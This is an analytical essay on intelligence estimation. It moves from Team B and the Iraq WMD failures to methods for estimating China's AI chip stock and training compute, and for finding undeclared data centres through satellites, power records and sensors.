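Critics often propose having outsiders challenge an estimate. The CIA tried this in 1976, when its director, George H. W. Bush, allowed panels of outside experts known as Team B to examine the evidence on Soviet strategic forces. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. It argued that official analysts paid too much attention to weapons they could count and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did.

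This criticism of the method was reasonable, and analysts had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s after overestimating them during the missile gap. But many of the panel's own conclusions were wrong. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they had built by then. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have done so unnoticed, and analysts reasoned about Iraq in much the same way 26 years later.

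This was partly because Team B's organisers deliberately picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official estimates did, so the exercise could expose complacency but not exaggeration. The WMD Commission recommends groups with a licence to be "troublesome", but warns that they must take genuinely contrarian positions, not just more hawkish ones as Team B did. A fairer test would have had one panel argue that the estimate was too low and another that it was too high, with both making forecasts that could be scored later. Even then, the truth might not have been halfway between them. In 2002 the dissenters were already inside the intelligence community, and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which rejected the judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme, came closer to the truth than the majority.

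### Do the checks improve accuracy?

The Iraq inquiries make a persuasive case that analysts skipped basic checks, but they are weak evidence that those checks would improve estimates in general. Investigators already knew the answer, and governments rarely commission inquiries into estimates that turned out right. Checks can also cast doubt on correct estimates. Suppose that a quarter of estimates are wrong, and that a review challenges 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. Of every 100 estimates, it will challenge 20 wrong ones and 30 right ones, so an agency that always defers to the reviewers will spoil more estimates than it fixes.

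Controlled experiments offer little support for analysis of competing hypotheses. In 2018 the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a test with 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just trained in the method. On an invented problem with a known answer, the analysts using the method were better at judging how useful the information was, but the untrained analysts gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The study was small, the task was artificial, and newly trained analysts may not show the method at its best. The result still weighs against making the method compulsory on the assumption that it works.

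Researchers in the same experiment also tested a simpler remedy. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Combining forecasts also helped in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, with thousands of volunteers. Working in teams helped too, and brief training in probability reduced forecasting error by about a tenth. The tournaments provide the best evidence available for any of these practices, because the volunteers gave numerical forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

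Most of the tournament questions, however, had clear answers within about a year, and many concerned events that forecasters could follow in the news. An estimate of a secret weapon may remain unsettled for decades, and the people running the programme may be misleading the analysts. Averaging the analysts' estimates can't correct the error if they all relied on the same false informant. For secret programmes, the case for checking sources and listing assumptions therefore rests mostly on logic and past failures, with little experimental support. The checks are still worth using where they are easy. Asking for the dimensions of an Italian rocket would have taken far less effort than the laboratory tests in which a CIA contractor spun the tubes at up to 90,000 revolutions a minute.

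## Estimating the scale of a rival's AI development

Analysts assessing Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 had almost nothing to count. A rival's AI development involves very large buildings and generates customs records and company accounts, so analysts have to decide what to count to answer their question.

The stock of AI chips a country's companies own limits all the AI work they can do on their own machines, from research to answering customers' questions. The number of chips in one cluster, a group connected closely enough to share a task, limits the size of the model they can train in one place. The compute a developer uses on a particular model is the best guide to what that model can do, while money and staff are better guides to how fast the whole effort might grow.

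These measures can differ greatly. Chinese companies probably had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, but Huawei's much-studied campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held only about 81,000 in August 2026.

Spending is easy to find but hard to convert into compute. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, a statement to a House committee, Chan (2026) compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. The gap in compute is probably wider, because a dollar buys less of it in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Nvidia's B300 chip offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best current chip, and smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Chan notes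 that as much as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese, but some of them work in the United States.

### Counting chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the most detailed public count. It estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold and allocates them to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia's Chinese customers, it uses reported revenues, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

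Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, take their totals from this database. They report 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

The paper calls these units chips, but Epoch counts H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. The difference is large for China. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, but they count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 has unusually fast memory and may be better than the H100 at running finished models, so the conversion understates its value for that purpose.

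The figures also seem to be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch added smuggled chips to its data on 30 April. The 1.12 million probably excludes them, because China's legal imports and Huawei's output add up to about that number. Two weeks earlier, Epoch had corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips that had inflated both the world total and the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten used data from before the correction, their 20.2 million should be nearer 19 million.

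ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up four sources of Chinese compute.

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
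| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, which would make sense only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The estimate of legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

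### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The first starts outside China, with indictments and press investigations that allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Epoch lowers this number to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The second method starts inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers need to attract customers. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by their yearly sales, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips each, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers.

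| Method | Median through 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes about 25%, but thinks the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled chips, the true number would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%.

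Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion in servers to a company that passed them on to China, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other case is a gap between the number of chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported and the number that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

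Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Some of the servers may not have held banned chips, but Malaysia is only one route, and the gap makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

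Epoch's estimate is close to ChinaTalk's, but the two share a source, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch based part of its resale model on the same work. The estimates also change a lot as new cases emerge. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro accusations became public.

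### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia.

Epoch reached the figure of 1.5 million by counting memory. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and China makes little of it.

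| Chip and memory supply | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, with slower and more plentiful memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with smuggled memory | 80,000 |

An estimate of the scale of a rival's AI development based on processors alone could be far too high, just as an estimate of Soviet missile numbers based on factory capacity would have been in 1961. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

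Chan considers the manufacture of advanced processors, rather than memory, the main bottleneck, and cites a press report that Chinese factories aim to increase production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many chips.) SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which over a year is 27 times the lower figure. With a difference that big, probably either one of the two has the wrong unit or they are counting different things.

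The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work Feith cites, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. By Epoch's figures, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so this is 210,000–540,000 H100-equivalents, well below 880,000. Foreign memory may explain part of the difference. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the Institute's estimate is 1–2% of American production.

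Estimates of past production can change a lot too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put Huawei's reported 2024 output at 200,000 chips. Epoch's later data, which ChinaTalk uses, show about 1.25 million chips since the start of 2024. If those data stop at the end of 2025, about 450,000 of the chips date from 2024.

All these conversions rely on manufacturers' advertised speeds. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably fall further short of their advertised speed.

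### Rented chips, lost chips and a reconciled total

Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad legally, subject to restrictions on particular users and uses. Projects in Southeast Asia account for most of ChinaTalk's estimate of foreign rentals, including a cluster in Malaysia involving Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If Oracle owns a chip there and ByteDance rents it, the chip appears under Oracle in a table of owners and under ByteDance in a table of users, so adding the two tables would count it twice.

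Whether an estimate should include rented chips depends on the decision it will inform. They matter for estimating what Chinese developers can train this year, but Washington could try to cut off access in a crisis. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips are useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. A reader objected that this delay should not prevent training, which seems right, since the chips mostly exchange data with each other within the data centre. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

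ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. If 5% failed each year, a batch would lose about 14% of its chips in three years. But the oldest chips are also the weakest. The A100s and A800s that China bought legally have the computing power of only about 100,000 H100s, so losing all of them would lower the total by less than 4%. Losses could matter more among smuggled chips, because Nvidia doesn't service them. Epoch's ownership data also include chips as soon as the manufacturer delivers them to its immediate customer, so some may not be running until months later.

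Much of the apparent disagreement about China's total comes from what each figure includes.

| What the figure includes | H100-equivalents, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Epoch's total for China, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it, apparently without smuggling | 1.12 million |
| The same, plus Epoch's median for smuggling | 1.78 million |
| ChinaTalk's total without foreign rental | 1.82 million |
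| ChinaTalk's total with foreign rental | 2.8 million |

The two middle figures both come to about 9% of the world total, but ChinaTalk's includes less smuggling and counts Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei. Epoch's separate study of customs and production data found that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. These estimates share some data, but together they make a figure of 2 or 3% very hard to defend.

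As a second check, ChinaTalk asked another writer to estimate how much compute China would need to train and run its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, but said his method was less precise and relied more on guesswork, so luck may explain much of the match. A comment under the first article cites a Chinese government speech that claimed 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if they meant 8-bit, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

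Any such total soon goes out of date. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is larger than the world stock that Koopmanschap and Barten report.

### Reading a data centre from above

Analysts can also estimate a rival's computing power from its data centres. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the data centre has to remove. Epoch identifies large sites from public sources, counts their cooling units in satellite images and estimates how much heat the units can handle. This gives each site's power, and so a rough number of chips. Permits and company statements help to check the result. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalogue covers sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. The share is low mainly because Epoch looked only for large, visible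 sites, so the rest is not necessarily hidden.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what outsiders can learn from such pictures. At a resolution of 50 cm or better, an analyst can often recognise the following:

- main halls, which are large buildings with flat, pale roofs;
- substations, which appear as grey lots with transformers and thin steel frames;
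- cooling towers, which have rows of large round fans;
- backup generators, which stand in rows of plain boxes beside the halls.

One test case was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built for its models. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts (MW). In a satellite picture, a third looked about as large as the second, so the study put its capacity at 150 MW too. This closely fits the utility's plans, which bring the site to 300 MW. But the utility had announced the extra 150 MW months before the satellite took the picture, so this was not a blind test.

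Epoch's cooling model gave a much wider range for Colossus, about 200 to 500 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, that would be enough for 143,000 to 357,000 H100s. The site reportedly has 200,000 chips. The study's author also helped annotate Colossus for Epoch's catalogue, so the two analyses are not independent.

Estimates based on substations can also miss much of a site's power, because on-site gas turbines supply electricity that doesn't pass through the grid connection. In 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 turbines at Colossus, although xAI's permits covered only 15. The company later removed some, and the study counted 12 in an image from October.

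The other case concerns the construction dates of a 100 MW site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The data centre company Khazna announced the site in October 2024 and said it would open by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from May and June show workers still laying material over them. The metal framework seems to have been nearly complete only in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April the company had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

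Both sites were already well documented, so the study does not show that the same method works on a site whose owner hides it. The method can fail even at a known site, because some of Amazon's designs show no clear cooling equipment and a still image does not show how fast the fans are turning. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number or type of chips, and neither case refutes their claim about the type.

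### Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus is a more relevant test because a rival's company runs it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows its construction from the first land clearing in October 2023.

| Date of image | What it shows | Estimated H100-equivalents in operation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with coloured blurs over some cooling fans | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Water vapour above Building 1; cooling towers but no vapour at Building 4, and a crane overhead | 19,000 |
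| May 2026 | Blurred fans and parked cars at Building 4 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Blurred fans at Building 5 | 81,000 |

A moving fan leaves coloured blurs in a satellite image because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. The blurs are good evidence that the cooling system is running, and therefore that something in the building is producing heat. Epoch left out the campus's northern zone, which lacks the cooling that AI chips would need.

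Epoch can't see how full the racks are. It assumes that 76% of them contain equipment, the rate reported for the wider Horinger district. If the campus were half full, its estimate would fall from 81,000 to about 53,000, and if it were full, the estimate would rise to 107,000. Huawei may also have installed a different mix of chips. Better images would do little to reduce either uncertainty, but a purchase order or someone who had walked through the building could resolve both.

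At the end of 2025, the 19,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger were less than 3% of the roughly 700,000 that Huawei had produced. An estimate based on known sites should be lower than one based on chip supply, because outsiders know only some of the sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats even the verified Chinese clusters in its data as a lower bound. The missing chips may be in smaller server rooms, with Huawei's customers, in warehouses or at large sites that nobody has found, and finding such sites would require a separate search. If the known sites seemed to hold more chips than the country could have obtained, analysts would know that they had overestimated the sites or missed a source of supply.

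### From megawatts to a training run

Analysts can use the formula C = N × p × u × t to estimate training compute from a site's power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity, so each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kW of the site's power.

For a 100 MW site:

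N = 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer achieves 40% of that, and the run lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), then:

C ≈ 71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The estimate of 1.4 kW per chip seems reasonable. At that rate, the 300 MW at Colossus would power about 214,000 H100s, close to the reported 200,000 chips. Worldwide, AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If that covers the chips alone, as Epoch's power figures normally do, doubling it to allow for other equipment gives about 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent.

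The other inputs are less certain. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 kW per chip, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, as at Horinger | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% or 50% utilisation | 1.7 or 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 or 180 days | 1.5 or 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Only half the chips work on the run | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
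| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

Changing any one of these assumptions alters the estimate by at most a factor of three, but the effects multiply. With 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent and half the chips running at 30% utilisation for 60 days, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 1 kW, all the chips, 50% utilisation and 180 days, it is 7.8 × 10²⁶, about 21 times as much. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would double the higher total, making it about 42 times the lower one. All these calculations assume that the site has 100 MW, which may also be uncertain, since the top of Epoch's cooling estimate for Colossus was two and a half times the bottom.

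The type of chip matters because Huawei's chips do less arithmetic than Nvidia's for the same electricity. Horinger's computers use 170 MW, not counting cooling. An analyst who assumed they ran on Nvidia chips would divide that by 1.4 kW per H100 and get 121,000 H100-equivalents, 50% more than Epoch's estimate. Even a perfect measurement of the power would not prevent this error.

### Why capacity does not reveal use

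The same 71,000 chips could train one large model for 90 days, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. All these jobs need electricity and cooling, so moving fans do not show which one is under way. Thermal cameras could add evidence of how heavily a site is being used, though they could not identify the job either. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can detect heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

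Knowing who owns the chips may not reveal who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A foreign service that counted only the chips they owned would badly underestimate two of the leading American developers. Similarly, Huawei owns the chips at Horinger in China, but another company may be training models on them.

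Developers used to publish some of the missing numbers. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed the total compute used to train GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Developers now commonly withhold such details. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information on the hardware used for at least 40% of top models, and notes that Epoch's database has training hardware for only 38% of the closed models it covers. When developers don't disclose the type of chip, the number of chips or the length of the training run, outsiders have to estimate them.

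The gaps make it hard to tell how far Chinese developers have moved to Chinese chips. Hugging Face could find only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that names Huawei's chips in its training documents. Press reports say that DeepSeek trains on them too, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its model documentation. If the reports are right, an estimate based on Nvidia chips will overstate how much compute DeepSeek gets from the electricity it uses.

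## Searching for undeclared AI data centres

Outsiders can estimate what a data centre holds only once they know where it is, and they don't know where most of Huawei's chips are.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from the news, satellite imagery or its own earlier research. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it also relies on land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. The turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, are across the state border in Mississippi, so someone who checked only Tennessee's permits would have missed them. A foreign intelligence service looking for an undeclared site in China would probably have far fewer such documents. Finding a site does not always reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch can only speculate that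 Google DeepMind uses the chips.

### What each method can find

| Method | What it can show | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and radar satellites | Construction, buildings, cooling equipment, substations | Nothing |
| Thermal satellites | Whether equipment is giving off heat | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | The same exterior in finer detail and from the side | Permission to fly over |
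| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Help from the power company |
| Signals | Data traffic in and out of a site; what people say about it | Nothing, in principle |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Access to the area, unless agents place them secretly |
| Agents | Purpose, equipment and owner | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | The same | Legal protection, and permission to question staff |

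Satellites are the natural starting point because they can cover whole provinces without anyone's permission. Thermal images are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one, since factories and power stations also give off heat. SatVu, which operates HotSat-2, claims that a future group of satellites could image the same place up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a thermal drone survey of a 50 MW unit at the Vineland data centre, which was reported to start in October 2025. Cooling equipment covered the roof, but all of it was cold, so the unit was not yet running. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring. SynMax also already knew where to send its drone, and a hostile state would probably refuse such a flight.

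An AI data centre uses a lot of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Electricity records could therefore reveal one, but other businesses have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some very large, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run day and night. The records would not cover a site that generates its own power. China's main power companies are state-owned, so a foreign intelligence service could not expect their help.

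Signals intelligence has a different weakness. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but in a single data centre this traffic stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the outside connection to carry only occasional downloads and uploads, like those of many other businesses. Intercepted conversations about late electrical transformers or broken cooling pumps might reveal more.

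Ground sensors can detect the vibration of fans and compressors, even at an underground site hidden from cameras. But they have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

Human sources can provide information that sensors cannot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to work and says they have strong precedents. But the chance of a leak depends on how many people know about the site. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 do.

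*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could help reveal a hidden site. Some suppliers may be in third countries, where the host state has less control over what they disclose.

### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten rate three of these methods at four sizes of facility, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it.

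| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellites | Aircraft | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Work | Work in part |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Work in part | Work in part |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail |

They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They think that if owners actively conceal their sites, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Perhaps a million chips have not been traced to an owner, which roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be.

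The drop is mostly due to cooling. A 10 MW site needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, but its computers fit in a building of roughly 2,000 m². In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of big towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 MW, a data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

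Even at 10 MW the search is harder than these percentages suggest. In a country with a million smaller commercial buildings, 3% would still be 30,000 buildings with some kind of cooling tower. The searcher has to distinguish tall towers on the ground from the small units on some office roofs. American building statistics may also be a poor guide to China.

The direct evidence for the 10 MW threshold comes from a program for classifying satellite images that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

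Four misses are very little evidence for a general rule. A classifier that found half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the classifier found. If there were ten, a classifier that found only 80% of such sites would have an 11% chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

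Whether a site crosses the detection threshold depends on how much power it uses and how much heat it gives off. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. At Horinger's 2.1 kW, however, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips would draw at least 21 MW, so it should be easier to spot than a site with the same computing power from Nvidia chips. This difference will shrink if Huawei's chips become more efficient.

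A site at the limit, with 10,000 H100s, could still use more than 100 times GPT-3's training compute in a 100-day run. Whether a government should worry about a site this small depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that amount to fall as training methods improve.

### Data centres under water

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives underwater data centres as an example of sites that would be hard to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a leading model in one and whether anyone would notice.

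Existing underwater data centres are small. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and later ended the project, while the Chinese company Highlander runs a commercial cluster off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150–200 MW, or 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each. No one has yet demonstrated 2 MW in a fully submerged capsule.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large AI cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many common faults require someone to unplug a connector or clean a fibre, which is very hard to do in a sealed underwater capsule. The operator could install spare equipment instead, but this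 would be expensive and involve long delays.

Once the capsules were running, they would be hard for outsiders to detect. Neither ordinary nor radar satellites can detect them at the depths companies use now. Their heat would usually be too weak to distinguish from natural variation in sea temperature, which is about 0.3–0.5 °C even in relatively stable waters. But Teague and colleagues calculate that in calm water, such as a lake or a sheltered bay, the surface would warm by 0.7 °C or more, which a satellite might pick up.

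Underwater microphones would have a somewhat better chance, because transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz. A sonobuoy, a floating listening device, might detect the hum from 5 to 20 km away. That would generally put it inside the host state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum, so someone would still need to inspect the seabed, probably with a small sonar vehicle. The range is also very uncertain, because Teague and colleagues' estimate of the loudness could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, which would change the range tenfold under their formula.

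Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and satellites can photograph them and the shipyards able to build the capsules. Regular repairs would also bring ships back to the same spot. But a cable might attract no attention if a ship laid it before monitoring began, or as part of what looked like ordinary commercial work.

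Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centres are technically possible but a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, and they consider hidden sites on land a greater risk. They relied on rough calculations rather than trials with real sensors. Their conclusion still seems reasonable because it depends mainly on how hard the centres would be to build and repair, and the evidence on that is better than the evidence on sound or heat.

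### False leads

A search also produces false alarms, which can take up most of an agency's time. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, not counting supercomputing centres and the factories that resemble data centres from above. A list of 1,000 candidate sites is therefore plausible.

Suppose one of the 1,000 sites is an undeclared AI data centre, and a classifier wrongly flags 2% of the others. The classifier will produce about 20 false leads. If it has an 80% chance of flagging the real site, each lead has less than a 4% chance of being correct. If an agency sent an agent to every flagged site, nearly all the visits would be wasted.

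A cheap second check can help a great deal. If checking electricity records rules out 95% of the false leads and keeps 80% of real sites, about one false lead will remain on average, and there is a 64% chance that the real site will still be on the list. The chance that a remaining lead is genuine rises to about 39%.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume here that errors in the satellite images and the electricity records are unrelated, but a chemical plant that looks like a data centre because of its large cooling towers will probably use a lot of electricity too. If the electricity records cleared only half of the false leads, ten would remain, and the chance that a remaining lead was genuine would be about 6%. A better second check would look for something that chemical plants lack, such as deliveries of servers.

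### What a failed search shows

Suppose that analysts think there is a probability p that a rival has a hidden site, and that their search has a probability d of finding it if it exists. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

P(site | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Probability before the search | After finding nothing, if detection was 30% likely | After finding nothing, if detection was 80% likely |
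|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |

If analysts start with a 20% probability that an undeclared data centre exists, a search that finds nothing should make that probability low if the search was good, but barely change it if the search was poor. As with the Soviet missile sites, a report that analysts found nothing means little unless it also gives the chance that they would have found a site if one existed.

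A second search with an independent 30% chance of success would lower the 15% to about 11%, but one that used the same satellites to look for the same cooling towers would leave it close to 15%.

Finding nothing should also change the kind of site that analysts expect. Suppose they initially see a 10% chance of one large hidden site, which a search would find 80% of the time, and a 10% chance of one small hidden site, which it would find 10% of the time. After a failed search, the chance of a large site falls to about 2%, while the chance of a small one falls only to about 9%. A single figure for "a hidden site" would obscure this difference, even though the two kinds of site would pose very different dangers.

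### Training across many sites

All this assumes that a large training run needs a large building. Developers have preferred big sites because the chips training a model must repeatedly combine their results, which is easiest over short, fast connections. Researchers have been looking for ways to reduce the data exchanged between chips, for example by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes.

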